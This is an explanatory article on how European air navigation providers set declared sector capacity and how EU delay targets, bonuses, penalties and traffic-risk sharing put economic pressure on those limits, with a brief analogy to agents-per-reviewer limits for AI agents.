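# Performance targets and economic pressure on declared air traffic capacity

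## Air traffic sectors, declared capacity and delay

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart. The controllers in a given airspace work for an air navigation service provider, which is usually a national monopoly. Providers divide the sky into blocks called sectors and put a small team of controllers in charge of each one. A team can handle only so many flights at once, so the provider states in advance how many flights per hour a sector can accept, which is called the sector's declared capacity. When airlines plan more flights through a sector than its declared capacity allows, some of those flights wait on the ground.

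En-route delay totalled 22.4 million minutes in 2024 and cost airlines about €2.8 billion, according to the Performance Review Commission's *Performance Review Report* (2025). The European Union sets targets for this delay and ties financial incentives to them, while airlines press for less delay and lower charges. Declared capacity is meant to protect controllers from overload, but it also determines how much delay a provider causes.

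### Sectors and the people who work them

A sector has a floor and a ceiling as well as sides, so sectors can be stacked. At the Maastricht control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-western Germany, two people always work a sector together, according to the pilots' federation IFALPA (2017). The executive controller talks to the pilots, while the other controller plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. Pilots hear little of this work, and a controller who is silent on the radio may be working out which aircraft are in the way of a descending flight, when it must start down, and how steeply it must descend to pass below them.

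Controllers generally reach the limit of their attention long before a sector runs out of physical space. The usual minimum spacing en route is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, so a square of sky fifty miles on a side could hold about a hundred aircraft at a single altitude. But Senger, in *The Luxembourg high*, reports a ceiling of 14 aircraft at any one moment for one Maastricht sector. Controllers have to watch each aircraft, speak to its pilots and plan its path around the others. IFATCA (2024), the controllers' international federation, accordingly calls controller workload the primary element in setting declared capacity.

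A count of flights is only a rough proxy for that workload. *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) is a note from the research centre of EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe. It found that the same number of flights could produce quite different amounts of work in simulation. Aircraft cruising level along parallel routes need little attention, while a smaller number climbing and descending through one another's paths may need a great deal.

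### How a provider arrives at the number

Flynn and colleagues distinguish sector capacity from declared capacity. Sector capacity is the largest number of flights that can enter a sector in an hour without pushing controllers' workload past a set threshold. Declared capacity is the number that the provider reports to the central flow management unit, after making its own assessment, so that the unit can protect the sector.

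EUROCONTROL estimates sector capacity with a simulation called CAPAN, which Russo describes in *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*. The simulator runs a day's traffic through a sector and assigns a fixed time to each task the traffic creates, such as a radio call, a search for conflicts or a call to the next sector. A curve fitted to the results relates flights per hour to minutes of work. Capacity is the number of flights per hour at which recorded work reaches 70% of the hour, or 42 minutes. The other 30% covers what the simulator cannot count as separate events, such as general monitoring of the radar screen and recuperation. At least two working controllers from each unit check the routes, tasks and results. The 70% threshold is a convention that not all countries share. At a 2025 workshop whose questions and answers appear in ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025), a participant put the figure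 at 60% in Brazil and Saudi Arabia and 90% at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Vern Payne, answering for the FAA, attributed its higher figure to automation that relieves controllers of routine duties.

Providers may declare a capacity above or below the model's output. In the Maastricht airspace that Flynn and colleagues studied, the model gave one sector 42 flights an hour where the declared figure was 33, and gave another 45 where the declared figure was 50. One good reason to declare a lower figure is that flights arrive in waves, which an hourly count does not show. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, gives a hypothetical example of the usual remedy, which is to reduce the hourly figure. A sector that could safely handle a smooth flow of 45 level flights an hour might be given a figure of 38 to allow for waves, or 30 if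 a seasonal airport nearby generates many climbs and descents. Maastricht also sets limits on the number of flights in any twenty minutes and the number of aircraft in the sector at once.

Luxembourg High, a sector that Maastricht created from the upper part of its Luxembourg airspace in April 2013, shows how much declared capacity depends on judgement. Experts at the centre set a new sector's capacity by comparing it with similar sectors, and by simulation where the airspace has changed. They then cut that figure by a quarter while controllers get used to the arrangement. Luxembourg High's reduced capacity was 45 flights an hour. A capacity team met twice a day to review controllers' feedback, which soon indicated that they could handle more flights, and after a week the team raised the capacity to 55. After Senger, a controller at the centre, had written an account of this process, a problem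 emerged that the week of favourable feedback had not revealed. Controllers had become concerned about flights descending towards Paris while the new sector was open, and after several meetings the centre took the configuration out of use until it could investigate.

### From excess demand to a later take-off

International rules require air traffic flow management (ATFM) wherever traffic at times exceeds declared capacity (CANSO, *Air Traffic Management ATFM Toolkit*, 2026). In Europe, the Network Manager, a EUROCONTROL function, coordinates flows across the continent. Each control centre also has a flow management position, an ATFM desk that the provider staffs.

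Delay is supposed to be the last resort. Under the *ATCFM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025), the Network Manager's handbook, staff first look for more capacity by opening additional sectors or negotiating a higher "monitoring value", the hourly count of entering flights above which they consider taking action. They can also send flights by other routes or at other altitudes. If these measures are not enough, they apply a flow regulation, a temporary cap on traffic into the sector. LVNL (2024), the Dutch provider, likewise tells airlines that a regulation is applied only when no other option is available.

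Suppose a sector has a declared capacity of 28 flights an hour, and flight plans show 33 an hour due to enter it from 8:00 until noon. The flow management position decides on a regulation, and the Network Manager activates it. Software then divides the four hours into 112 slots, a little over two minutes apart, and assigns flights to them roughly in the order they would have reached the sector.

One of these flights expects to take off at 9:00 and enter the sector at 10:00. At 33 flights an hour, it is the 66th in line. The 66th slot comes up at about 10:21, so the flight has to leave 21 minutes late. Two hours before it is due to leave the gate, the airline and the departure tower receive a calculated take-off time of 9:21. The aircraft spends the difference on the ground, and the Network Manager's system records 21 minutes of ATFM delay. (The real procedure has refinements. The software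 holds back a few slots for late changes and tries every minute to find the flight an earlier one, and a flight that crosses several regulated sectors takes the delay of the worst.)

The delay is very sensitive to the declared capacity. With a capacity of 30 flights an hour instead of 28, the same flight would wait about 12 minutes, and at 33 it would not wait at all. The controllers on duty would have to handle more aircraft, with no added staff or sectors.

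More flights can enter a regulated sector than the declared rate allows, because flights depart somewhat early or late and do not always follow their plans. The Network Manager's handbook calls this over-delivery. It defines an overload as a controller's report of having had to handle more traffic than the controller judged safe, and either can occur without the other.

EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026) reports an average en-route ATFM delay of 1.7 minutes per flight in 2025, against an EU target of 0.9. This average includes flights that left on time, so the delay per affected flight is much longer. In 2024, when the average was 2.13 minutes, only about one flight in eight had any en-route ATFM delay, and those flights were delayed by about 17 minutes on average. The delay is also concentrated in a few control centres. The Performance Review Commission found that five of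 Europe's 65 centres generated 45.5% of it.

### Splitting and merging sectors

How much traffic a control centre can take depends on the capacity of each sector and the number of sectors open. At night, one team may work a large merged sector. As traffic builds, the supervisor splits it, and a second team takes over part of the airspace and the aircraft in it. Maastricht set the merged Luxembourg sector at 55 flights an hour, and its two halves at 55 for the upper and 50 for the lower. Splitting therefore comes close to doubling the capacity of the same airspace, although a flight that climbs from one half into the other counts in both. It also doubles the number of controllers needed and adds a boundary they have to coordinate across.

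A provider that is short of controllers cannot open all the sectors it has designed, whatever capacity it has declared for each. The Performance Review Commission tracks this through sector hours, the total time a centre keeps its sectors open, and finds that delay tends to rise where sector hours fall. Karlsruhe, which controls upper airspace over Germany, had about as much traffic in 2024 as in 2017, but it had fewer staff, ran 17% fewer sector hours and had 70% more delay. At Marseille, sector hours rose by 11% between 2019 and 2024 while traffic grew by 3%, and delay fell by 27%.

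Between 2018 and 2024, Budapest's traffic grew by 23% and its sector hours fell by 14%. The declared capacity of some sectors rose significantly, but delay still increased roughly eightfold. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of staffing, because traffic, weather and airspace design also changed. They do show that declared capacity per sector can rise while the number of open sectors falls, so a higher declared capacity does not mean that a centre has more people at work.

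### Who decides what

The air navigation service provider assesses and declares the capacity of its sectors, trains and rosters the controllers, and decides when to split a sector. If talks with the Network Manager and the airlines fail to produce agreement, the provider's flow management position decides whether to regulate traffic, according to Pierre. It also assigns the official cause of the delay, such as lack of capacity, lack of staff or bad weather. The Network Manager coordinates the details, allocates take-off times and takes charge of measures that span several centres.

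Airlines create the demand by filing flight plans, bear the delays, and pay for the service through charges. They can give their views in the daily planning conferences but do not set a sector's declared capacity.

Providers operate under the Single European Sky, the EU's framework for air traffic management. The European Commission sets Union-wide performance targets for multi-year reference periods, and the current period runs from 2025 to 2029. Each state then writes a performance plan with local targets and incentives for its provider. National supervisory authorities, which EU law requires to be independent of the providers they oversee, monitor and report on the results. The Performance Review Board (PRB), a panel of seven experts called the Performance Review Body until 2025, advises the Commission. The European Commission's *Performance Review Board of the Single European Sky* explains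 that the board recommends targets, assesses the draft plans and monitors performance every year, but that its opinions are not binding.

The Performance Review Commission (PRC) is a separate body, despite the similar name. It is EUROCONTROL's independent reviewer and also covers countries outside the EU. It publishes analysis and recommendations but does not set targets.

An air traffic provider declares the limit that determines its own delay. Under pressure to reduce delay, it can recruit and train controllers, which takes years and costs money, or it can declare a higher limit, which may be justified if the old one was too cautious. Outsiders cannot easily tell a justified increase from an unsafe one, because the safe maximum is itself an estimate. Senger asked in 2013 whether the balance between safety and revenue in these figures is decided by the managers who have to defend them to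 the member states or by the controllers who have to work with them.

Declared capacity shows what can happen to a limit on human supervision when the organisation that sets it earns money, or takes blame, according to how much gets through. The same problem arises with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps largely on their own. A company that runs many agents has to set an agents-per-reviewer limit, the number one person may supervise at the same time. Each agent added to a reviewer's load raises output immediately, while the errors that a stretched reviewer misses may surface much later or never, and the company that sets the limit also collects the gain. Air traffic control has used a written limit of this kind for decades, and since 2012 under EU performance targets, so there is a record of what the organisations that set it have done.

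## The European delay target and how it is set

The EU's performance scheme sets a target for delay but does not prescribe how many flights an hour a provider must accept in a sector. The indicator measures only the delay that remains, regardless of how the provider has reduced it.

### The law behind the target

The performance scheme dates from 2009. Agence Europe's *European Commission appoints new Performance Review Board* (2025) describes it as economic regulation of monopoly providers. The scheme's reference periods so far are RP1 (2012–2014), RP2 (2015–2019), RP3 (2020–2024) and RP4 (2025–2029).

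In October 2024 the EU adopted a new basic law for the Single European Sky, Regulation (EU) 2024/2803. It repealed the old provisions on targets and charges, but these continue to apply for the whole of RP4, according to the Performance Review Board's *SES Performance and Charging Scheme*. RP5 will therefore be the first period under the new provisions.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/317* (2019) contains the working rules. They cover safety, environment, capacity and cost-efficiency, and "capacity" here means delay. Annex I defines the indicators. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3128* (2024) replaced the whole annex from January 2025. The new text adds indicators for monitoring, but delay per flight is still the only en-route capacity measure on which providers have a target.

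### What the indicator measures

The indicator is the average number of minutes of en-route ATFM delay per flight attributable to air navigation services. For a single flight:

delay = calculated take-off time − estimated take-off time

The average is the total of these delays over a calendar year, divided by the number of flights. The count includes every flight under instrument flight rules, which airliners normally follow.

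The estimated take-off time is the latest estimate of when the aircraft will leave its stand, plus the time it needs to taxi. If a flight is already running an hour late for the airline's own reasons and the airline has updated its estimate, that hour does not count against the provider. The indicator measures the delay that flow management imposes and excludes any further delay after that, such as waiting for a missing passenger.

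Delay "attributable to air navigation services" includes delay caused by thunderstorms and strikes as well as staff shortages. The definition leaves out only exceptional events, and excluding even a major one can change the average only slightly. In 2022, national authorities reported 379,043 minutes of delay due solely to the outbreak of war in Ukraine. Removing those minutes lowered the Union-wide average from 1.74 minutes per flight to 1.69, according to the Performance Review Body's *Advice on the Union-wide target ranges for RP4 Annex I* (2023).

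National figures use the same formula, but each flight is counted in every country it crosses. Suppose 100 flights each cross three countries, and each country causes 30 minutes of delay in total. Each country's average is then 0.3 minutes per flight, while the average for the whole area is 0.9. A national target well below the Union-wide one may therefore be no stricter.

The Performance Review Body's *Advice on the Union-wide target ranges for RP4* (2023) points out that the indicator measures the lack of capacity, not the capacity that providers supply. A quiet centre and a centre that handles record traffic without delaying any flights both score zero. The score also does not show how hard the controllers worked.

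Declared capacity appears once in Annex I, in an over-delivery indicator that is part of the Network Manager's safety monitoring and has no target. The indicator measures the share of regulated time in which traffic exceeds a sector's declared capacity by more than 10%, using whatever capacity the provider has declared. In a sector with a declared capacity of 28 flights an hour, 33 flights would count as an excess, but they would not if the provider had declared 30, because 33 exceeds 30 by exactly 10%. Declaring a higher capacity can therefore improve both the delay figure and the over-delivery figure with the same number of aircraft in the sector.

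### Where the figure of 0.5 minutes comes from

For each year of RP2, the EU set a delay target of 0.5 minutes per flight. The Performance Review Body states that this figure took account of results in RP1 and of the "economic optimum level of delays". The reasoning behind such an optimum is that, beyond some point, the capacity needed to prevent another minute of delay costs more than the delay itself. To remove all delay, providers would need enough controllers for the busiest hours of the year, and airlines would pay for them during the quiet hours as well.

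This balance assumes that a provider has to pay for capacity. But a provider can raise its declared capacity with the same staff at almost no financial cost. A comparison of charges with delay costs would not show any resulting loss of safety.

Although delay had risen to 0.94 minutes by 2017, the body advised keeping the RP3 targets ambitious, with a limit of 0.5 minutes from 2023. The European Commission (2018) reported that the recommended targets could save €2.5 billion in delay costs over 2020–2024. The original RP3 targets were 0.9 minutes for 2020 and 2021, 0.7 for 2022, and 0.5 for 2023 and 2024. After the pandemic reduced air traffic, the EU tightened them to 0.35 for 2021 and 0.5 from 2022 onwards.

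The advice for RP4 took another route to the number. The Performance Review Body considered a target of zero unrealistic, so it added up the delay it thought providers could not reasonably avoid:

- For weather, it allowed 0.20 to 0.27 minutes per flight. The lower figure reflects average weather delay over ten years and the higher one the last five, which were worse.
- For disruptions outside air traffic control, such as industrial action at an airport, it allowed 0.01 to 0.03 minutes.
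- For other minor delays, it added a "system resilience buffer" of 0.10 minutes by 2029, with up to 0.20 in the earlier years.

The total for 2029 is 0.31 to 0.40 minutes. The body made no allowance for providers' own equipment failures or strikes, because it considered these matters for their management. It also made no allowance for the war in Ukraine, because it assumed that providers would have adapted to it.

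No term in this sum represents the number of flights that controllers can handle. The body instead assumed that providers would solve their recruitment and training problems by the end of 2024, and that the providers with the most delay could eliminate 75% to 90% of it by 2029.

The Performance Review Body did have some evidence that large reductions were possible without higher declared capacities. For each control centre, it compared the greatest number of sectors open at once on a given day with the greatest number open at once on any day of 2022. A centre that opened ten sectors at its yearly peak but only eight on a day with delay had what the body called a sector-opening gap. It calculated that days with such gaps accounted for 6.2 million of the year's 14.5 million minutes of delay. Without those minutes, the average delay would have been 1.00 minutes per flight instead of 1.74, which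 is still twice the target of 0.5. The body concluded that better planning could remove this part of the delay fairly quickly, without large-scale recruitment. That may be too hopeful, because a provider might reach its yearly peak only with overtime or a roster that it cannot repeat every day.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1688* (2024) eventually set targets looser than the whole of the range that the body had first advised:

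| Minutes per flight | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range advised in September 2023 | 0.41–0.50 | 0.38–0.50 | 0.35–0.50 | 0.33–0.40 | 0.31–0.40 |
| Target adopted in June 2024 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Network Manager's forecast of April 2023 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 0.97 | – | – |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the forecast covers EUROCONTROL's wider network, while the targets apply to the EU, Norway and Switzerland. But the gap is so wide that this difference in geography is unlikely to explain it.

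The Commission chose its figures partly for environmental reasons, since flights that avoid congested airspace fly further and burn more fuel. It acknowledged that many providers had cut or suspended controller training during the pandemic, that the war had pushed extra traffic into some countries, and that several centres would remain short of controllers in the first years of RP4. In setting the targets, it assumed that providers would add significant capacity early in the period.

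The Single Sky Committee, in which member states vote on such measures, gave a negative opinion. An appeal committee gave no opinion, and the Commission then adopted the decision. ATCEUC (2024), the European coordinating body for controllers' unions, had also objected, calling the proposed targets unrealistic and citing a newer network forecast of about 1.12 minutes of delay for 2025 and 1.04 for 2026. ATCEUC has an interest in less strict targets, but the forecast came from the network's own operations plan.

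The target has stayed at 0.5 minutes per flight through three rounds of target-setting, but the date for reaching it has moved. The date was 2015 in RP2, 2023 in the original plan for RP3, and 2028 in RP4. With the traffic that the Commission expects in 2029, an average of 0.5 minutes per flight would amount to about 5.3 million minutes of delay in the year. That is 63% less delay than in 2022, with about 27% more flights.

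### From a European average to national targets

The Network Manager's operations plan breaks the Union-wide target down into a reference value for each country and year. These values differ widely. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2026/1034* (2026), Estonia's falls from 0.06 minutes per flight in 2025 to 0.02, or a little over one second, in 2029. Estonia has little delay and has lost much of its traffic because of the war. Greece's reference value falls from 0.34 to 0.16.

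The Network Manager can also calculate the capacity profile that each control centre would need to meet its reference value, which turns the delay target into a capacity requirement. Because the requirement applies to the centre as a whole, a provider can meet it by opening more sectors or by raising the declared capacity of each one.

Every national supervisory authority then draws up a performance plan, and the state submits a draft to the Commission. States can also submit a joint plan, as France, Germany and four neighbours did. The Commission checks that the plan is complete, then compares the proposed delay targets with the reference values, taking local circumstances into account. If it finds the targets inconsistent with the Union-wide ones, it asks the state to revise them and can later require corrective measures. The draft targets apply in the meantime, and the state may adopt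 the final plan only after the Commission accepts the targets.

A state can ask to change its targets later if traffic differs from the forecast by at least 10%, or if the Network Manager's seasonal updates change its reference value by enough. For a state with a reference value of 0.34 minutes, a change of about 0.06 minutes is enough.

Greece shows how the procedure works when a state says that it cannot meet its reference value. In late 2024 it proposed the following targets:

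| Greece, minutes per flight | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Reference value | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Revised proposal | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Greece argued that a newer forecast predicted more traffic, that its provider had fallen behind with recruitment and investment in RP3, and that old technical systems would limit operations until they were replaced later in the period. It planned to increase the number of working controllers at its control centre by 35% over RP4. In May 2025, the European Commission rejected Greece's delay targets for 2025 and 2026 in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1040* (2025). It held that local circumstances did not justify targets twice as high as the reference values, and that Greece could take additional measures to make up for the late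 recruitment. In the same decision, it found fault with the plans of ten other states, mostly over cost.

Greece's revised plan, submitted in August 2025 and updated that October, adopted the reference values. The Performance Review Board doubted that the plan's measures were sufficient to achieve them. In *Commission Decision (EU) 2026/1032* (2026), the European Commission nevertheless accepted the targets, but urged Greece to take further measures and speed up those already planned. Greece had also added financial incentives for its provider to complete certain investments on time.

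That decision came on 23 April 2026, after the first of the five years had ended. The target of 0.34 minutes that the Commission had secured for 2025 was therefore too late to affect delay in that year. The formal test compares one delay figure with another, so a state can pass it by changing its figure. The Commission also reviews the means of reaching the target, but it gave its approval despite serious doubts about them.

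### The record since 2012

Europe has missed the delay target in most years, usually by a wide margin. In the Performance Review Commission's figures, which cover EUROCONTROL's wider area, delay rose from 0.62 minutes per flight in 2012 to 1.74 in 2018 and 2.13 in 2024. The table compares Union-wide targets with results for selected years.

| Year | Target | Result | Area of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
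| 2015–2017 | 0.5 | 0.73 to 0.93 | Single European Sky |
| 2018 | 0.5 | 1.79 | Single European Sky |
| 2020 | 0.9 | target met | Single European Sky |
| 2021 | 0.35 | target met | Single European Sky |
| 2022 | 0.5 | 1.74 | Single European Sky |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 2.13 | EUROCONTROL area |
| 2025 | 0.9 | 1.7 | EUROCONTROL area |

The results up to 2022 come from the Performance Review Body, which recalculated the RP2 figures on the RP3 basis. The official RP2 figures were based on flight information regions, the standard international divisions of airspace, but since RP3 they have been based on the airspace each provider controls. The two areas in the table also have slightly different results for the same year, such as 1.74 and 1.79 for 2018. These differences have little effect on the overall results.

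The two successes came when the pandemic had removed much of the traffic. There were fewer than half as many flights in 2020 as in 2019. In 2022, when traffic had recovered to around 80% of its 2019 level, delay returned to about its 2018 level. Average delay was lower in 2025 than in 2024, but it was still nearly double the target, which the Commission had already relaxed.

The Network Manager's forecast of March 2025 put delay above the target in every year of RP4. It allowed 0.49 minutes per flight for weather alone, whereas the Performance Review Body had allowed at most 0.27. If the newer allowance is right, weather would leave only 0.01 minutes for all other causes in 2028 and 2029, when the target is 0.5 minutes. Providers do have some influence over weather delay. The Performance Review Body notes that storms cause high delay when centres are already working at or near their maximum,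 and that additional capacity can reduce this delay.

### Whether a missed target still exerts pressure

Most people involved expect to miss the target, so it might seem to have little force. Repeated failure has also led the Commission to relax it. The rules require the Commission to set realistic targets and take past results into account, and after the delays of RP3 it opened RP4 at 0.9 minutes instead of 0.5. A provider that expects the target to be relaxed again has less reason to work hard to meet the current one.

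The Union-wide average hides large differences between providers. Over the five years to 2022, the French provider DSNA caused an average of 36% of all en-route delay and the German provider DFS 26%. Spain's ENAIRE caused 10% and Italy's ENAV only 1%, although those two handled comparable numbers of flights. A few large providers can therefore push Europe far above its target while many others are close to theirs. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2026/1033* (2026) records that Denmark proposed 0.10 minutes for 2025, below its reference value of 0.17.

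A small change in declared capacity could decide whether a provider close to its national delay target meets it. A provider far above its target is less likely to reach it, but can still reduce its excess delay considerably because delay responds so strongly to the declared rate. Whether that reduction is worth money depends on the incentive formula, which uses each provider's own figures rather than the European average.

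Pressure also comes from outside the provider during the day's operations. Annex I gives the Network Manager its own target for the percentage of initial delay that it saves through its actions and through joint procedures with providers and airlines. The staff who ask a centre to accept a higher monitoring value therefore work for an organisation that has an interest in the centre's answer, however far the annual average is from 0.5.

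Between 2012 and 2022, Maastricht and Cyprus each cut their share of European delay from around 10% to between 1% and 3%, according to the Performance Review Body. These cuts show what a provider can achieve under the scheme, but they do not show whether the target caused the improvement, or how much of it came from additional staff, better airspace design or higher declared capacities. It seems most plausible that the target puts the most pressure on providers close to meeting it, and less on the few that cause most of the delay.

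### Possible changes in RP5

The Performance Review Body acknowledged in 2023 that some of the scheme's indicators had shortcomings, but it had to work with them because nobody had agreed on replacements for RP4. The Commission has since commissioned a study for RP5 to assess the current rules, propose alternatives and examine their consequences, according to the Performance Review Board's *Study on the development of the Single European Sky* (2026). Participants at a workshop in Brussels on 15 and 16 September 2026 discussed this study and another on varying air navigation charges for environmental reasons. The Performance Review Board's *Invitation to the stakeholder consultation workshop on RP5* (2026) sets out an agenda and does not propose a new delay indicator.

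The transport workers' federation ETF (2025) wants more realistic indicators in RP5. It complains that the Commission has persistently put cost-efficiency ahead of the scheme's other aims.

The monitoring indicators in the new Annex I give some idea of what could replace or supplement average delay. The European Commission calls the information from them crucial for developing the scheme in future periods. One indicator is the share of a centre's delay that fell on days when traffic exceeded the Network Manager's January forecast. This would help to distinguish a centre that planned badly from one that received unexpected traffic.

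Another indicator measures peak throughput, the average number of flights per hour during a centre's three busiest hours of the day. It would reward centres for handling heavy traffic, which average delay does not. As a target, however, it could put more direct pressure on declared capacity than the current delay target does. A centre with no delay cannot improve its delay figure, but its peak throughput would still rise if its controllers accepted more flights in the busiest hours.

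## Bonuses, penalties and charges

An airline pays the same charge whether its flight leaves on time or waits an hour on the ground. Delay affects a provider's income only through a separate adjustment, which national authorities calculate once a year. Two other adjustments in the same rules, one for traffic and one for costs, have been worth far more.

### How a provider earns its money

The performance plan sets a provider's determined costs in advance for each year. These costs cover staff, other operating costs, depreciation, the cost of capital and exceptional items. Each year the state adds or subtracts adjustments, including any bonus or penalty for delay, and divides the total by the number of service units it expects. This gives the unit rate, the price that airlines pay per service unit.

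A service unit combines distance and weight. The regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2019 gives the formula:

service units = (distance in km ÷ 100) × √(maximum take-off weight in tonnes ÷ 50)

The distance runs in a straight line from the point where the flight enters the charging zone to the point where it leaves.

An imaginary provider with determined costs of €50 million and a forecast of 1 million service units and 250,000 flights a year has a unit rate of €50. A short-haul airliner with a maximum take-off weight of 78 tonnes that crosses 500 km of the provider's airspace uses 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 service units, so the airline pays €312.50.

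Holding that aircraft on the ground for 20 minutes does not reduce the charge. The provider loses the €312.50 only if the airline cancels the flight or sends it around the congested airspace and pays a neighbouring provider instead. Without another rule, a monopoly provider could cause a lot of delay and lose very little money.

### From a delay figure to a bonus or penalty

Article 11 of the regulation requires every performance plan to attach financial incentives to delay and cost, and Annex XIII sets out the calculations. There are no financial incentives for safety, which the European Commission explains by safety's "overriding nature".

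The calculation starts from a pivot value in minutes of delay per flight. In the simplest case, this is the national delay target, broken down by provider. The national supervisory authority sets a band of equal width above and below the pivot so that minor variations within it lead to no bonus or penalty.

Outside the band, the payment grows on what Annex XIII calls a "smooth sliding scale". It reaches its maximum when the result differs from the pivot by the alert threshold, which is the same change in the reference value that allows a state to ask for new targets. For a penalty on a straight-line scale:

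penalty = determined costs × maximum percentage × (result − pivot − half-width of band) ÷ (alert threshold − half-width of band)

The bonus works the same way in the other direction.

The national authority chooses the maximum bonus and penalty after consulting the provider and the airlines. The maximum bonus may not exceed 2% of the year's determined costs, and the maximum penalty must be at least as large as the maximum bonus. The regulation sets no upper limit on the penalty and no numerical minimum, but it requires the incentives to have a "material impact on revenue at risk". One authority could therefore choose 0.5% for both, and another could choose 2% for the bonus and 4% for the penalty.

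Bonuses and penalties change the unit rate two years later. A provider's bonus for 2025 slightly raises the rate airlines pay in 2027, and a penalty slightly lowers it. The discount from a penalty goes to whoever flies in 2027, in proportion to distance and weight, so an airline that was badly affected in 2025 and has since left the route gets nothing back.

### The formula with Finland's figures

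*Parameters for the calculation of financial advantages or disadvantages* gives the values that Traficom, Finland's transport agency, has set for RP4. For 2025 the pivot is 0.05 minutes per flight, the band runs from 0.045 to 0.055, and the alert threshold is 0.015. The full penalty therefore applies at 0.065 minutes or more, and the full bonus at 0.035 or less.

If the result is 0.060 minutes, it is 0.005 minutes beyond the edge of the band. The penalty reaches its maximum at 0.010 minutes beyond the edge, so the provider pays half the maximum. The table applies Finland's parameters to the imaginary provider above, with an assumed maximum bonus or penalty of 1% of determined costs. The euro amounts are illustrative and are not Finnish figures.

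| Average delay in 2025, minutes per flight | Share of the maximum | Illustrative payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035 or less | full bonus | +€500,000 |
| 0.040 | half bonus | +€250,000 |
| 0.045 to 0.055 | none | 0 |
| 0.060 | half penalty | −€250,000 |
| 0.065 or more | full penalty | −€500,000 |

A penalty of €250,000, spread over 1 million service units, lowers the 2027 unit rate by 25 cents. The €312.50 charge for the airliner would then fall by about €1.56.

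The full bonus and the full penalty are only 0.03 minutes of delay per flight apart, which is less than two seconds. For a provider with 250,000 flights a year, each sliding scale covers 2,500 minutes of delay, so with €500,000 at stake each minute is worth €200. Delay cost airlines about €125 a minute in 2024, so within these scales the provider would lose more per minute than airlines do.

A single morning's delay could move a provider through most of the penalty scale. The regulation in the earlier example, which held 33 planned flights an hour to 28 for four hours, would generate over 2,000 minutes of delay. That would add about 0.008 minutes to the imaginary provider's annual average and, if the provider had been at the upper edge of its band, cost it roughly €400,000. Declaring 30 flights an hour instead of 28 would cut the delay by more than a third.

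The penalty stops rising once delay passes the end of the scale. Greece's target for 2025 is 0.34 minutes and its alert threshold is about 0.06, so with a pivot equal to the target, the penalty would reach its maximum at about 0.40. The provider would then pay the same penalty at 0.45 minutes as at 2.0. Cutting its average delay from 2.0 minutes to 1.0 would greatly benefit airlines but would not reduce the penalty.

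### How the pivot itself can change the result

Since the payment depends on the distance from the pivot, a provider with a generous target can earn a bonus without improving. Romania's draft plan for RP4 shows this risk for terminal delay, which flow management imposes because of limits at the destination airport. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1049* (2025) records that Romania proposed targets of 0.32 to 0.40 minutes per flight, although its terminal delay had not exceeded 0.12 minutes per flight in any year of RP3.

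For terminal services, a provider earns the full bonus when delay is half the pivot value or less. With pivots equal to Romania's terminal delay targets, its provider could have repeated the delay of its worst year in RP3 every year and still earned the full bonus. The European Commission told Romania to justify those targets further or lower them. It had accepted the country's en-route delay targets, which matched the reference values.

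A very low pivot causes the opposite problem. If the pivot is 0.03 minutes and the band extends 0.03 minutes on either side, a provider with no delay is still inside the band, so it can incur a penalty but cannot earn a bonus.

National authorities may also choose a modulated pivot, which they reset each year using a method written into the performance plan. They must choose this option before the reference period begins and cannot change the method during it. Annex XIII allows two kinds of modulation, and a plan may use both.

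One kind of adjustment to the pivot follows traffic. In November the Network Manager publishes updated reference values for the coming year, which inform the new pivot. If a war or a new flow of holiday flights pushes unexpected traffic into a country, its provider gets a more lenient pivot and is not penalised for an incorrect forecast.

The other kind limits the scheme to delay caused by air traffic control capacity, routing, staffing and equipment, airspace management and special events. Delay from weather or strikes does not count. Poland's aviation authority (ULC) uses this approach for terminal services, according to its *Notification of annual pivot values*.

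Excluding weather seems fair because providers cannot prevent thunderstorms, but it relies on the provider's own flow management position to assign the cause of each delay. Under a restricted pivot, a regulation may cost the provider money if it is labelled "staffing" but not if it is labelled "weather". On a stormy day with two controllers off sick, either label could be defensible. The Performance Review Body's *PRB Monitoring Report 2018* notes that providers have some discretion over the codes and that their choices are hard to check afterwards. In 2018 delay coded as weather rose by 108%, while delay coded as staffing rose by 183%. Staffing delay would probably not have grown faster if providers had been relabelling staff shortages as weather on a large scale.

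In joint plans, such as the one that France, Germany and four neighbours share, bonuses and penalties also depend on delay across the whole group. If the group's delay exceeds its pivot and band, no member earns a bonus, and only members above their own pivots and bands pay penalties. If the group's delay is below its band, no member pays a penalty. A small provider with an excellent year can therefore lose its bonus because of a bad summer in France, and a provider with a poor year can avoid a penalty because its neighbours did well.

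### Traffic risk sharing

The traffic adjustment in Article 27 is usually larger. The unit rate is based on a traffic forecast, so a provider that handles more service units than forecast collects more than its determined costs, and one that handles fewer collects less. The provider keeps or bears the whole difference up to 2% of the forecast. Between 2% and 10%, it keeps or bears 30%, and airlines receive or pay the other 70% through the unit rate two years later. Airlines receive or pay all of the difference beyond 10%.

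| Traffic above forecast | Provider keeps, as a share of determined costs | Imaginary provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | €0.50 million |
| 2% | 2.0% | €1.00 million |
| 5% | 2.9% | €1.45 million |
| 10% or more | 4.4% | €2.20 million |

The losses from low traffic mirror these gains. The mechanism leaves out some costs, such as weather services and the supervisory authority's own budget, so the true gains and losses are a little smaller. National authorities may adjust the percentages but may not reduce the provider's exposure to risk.

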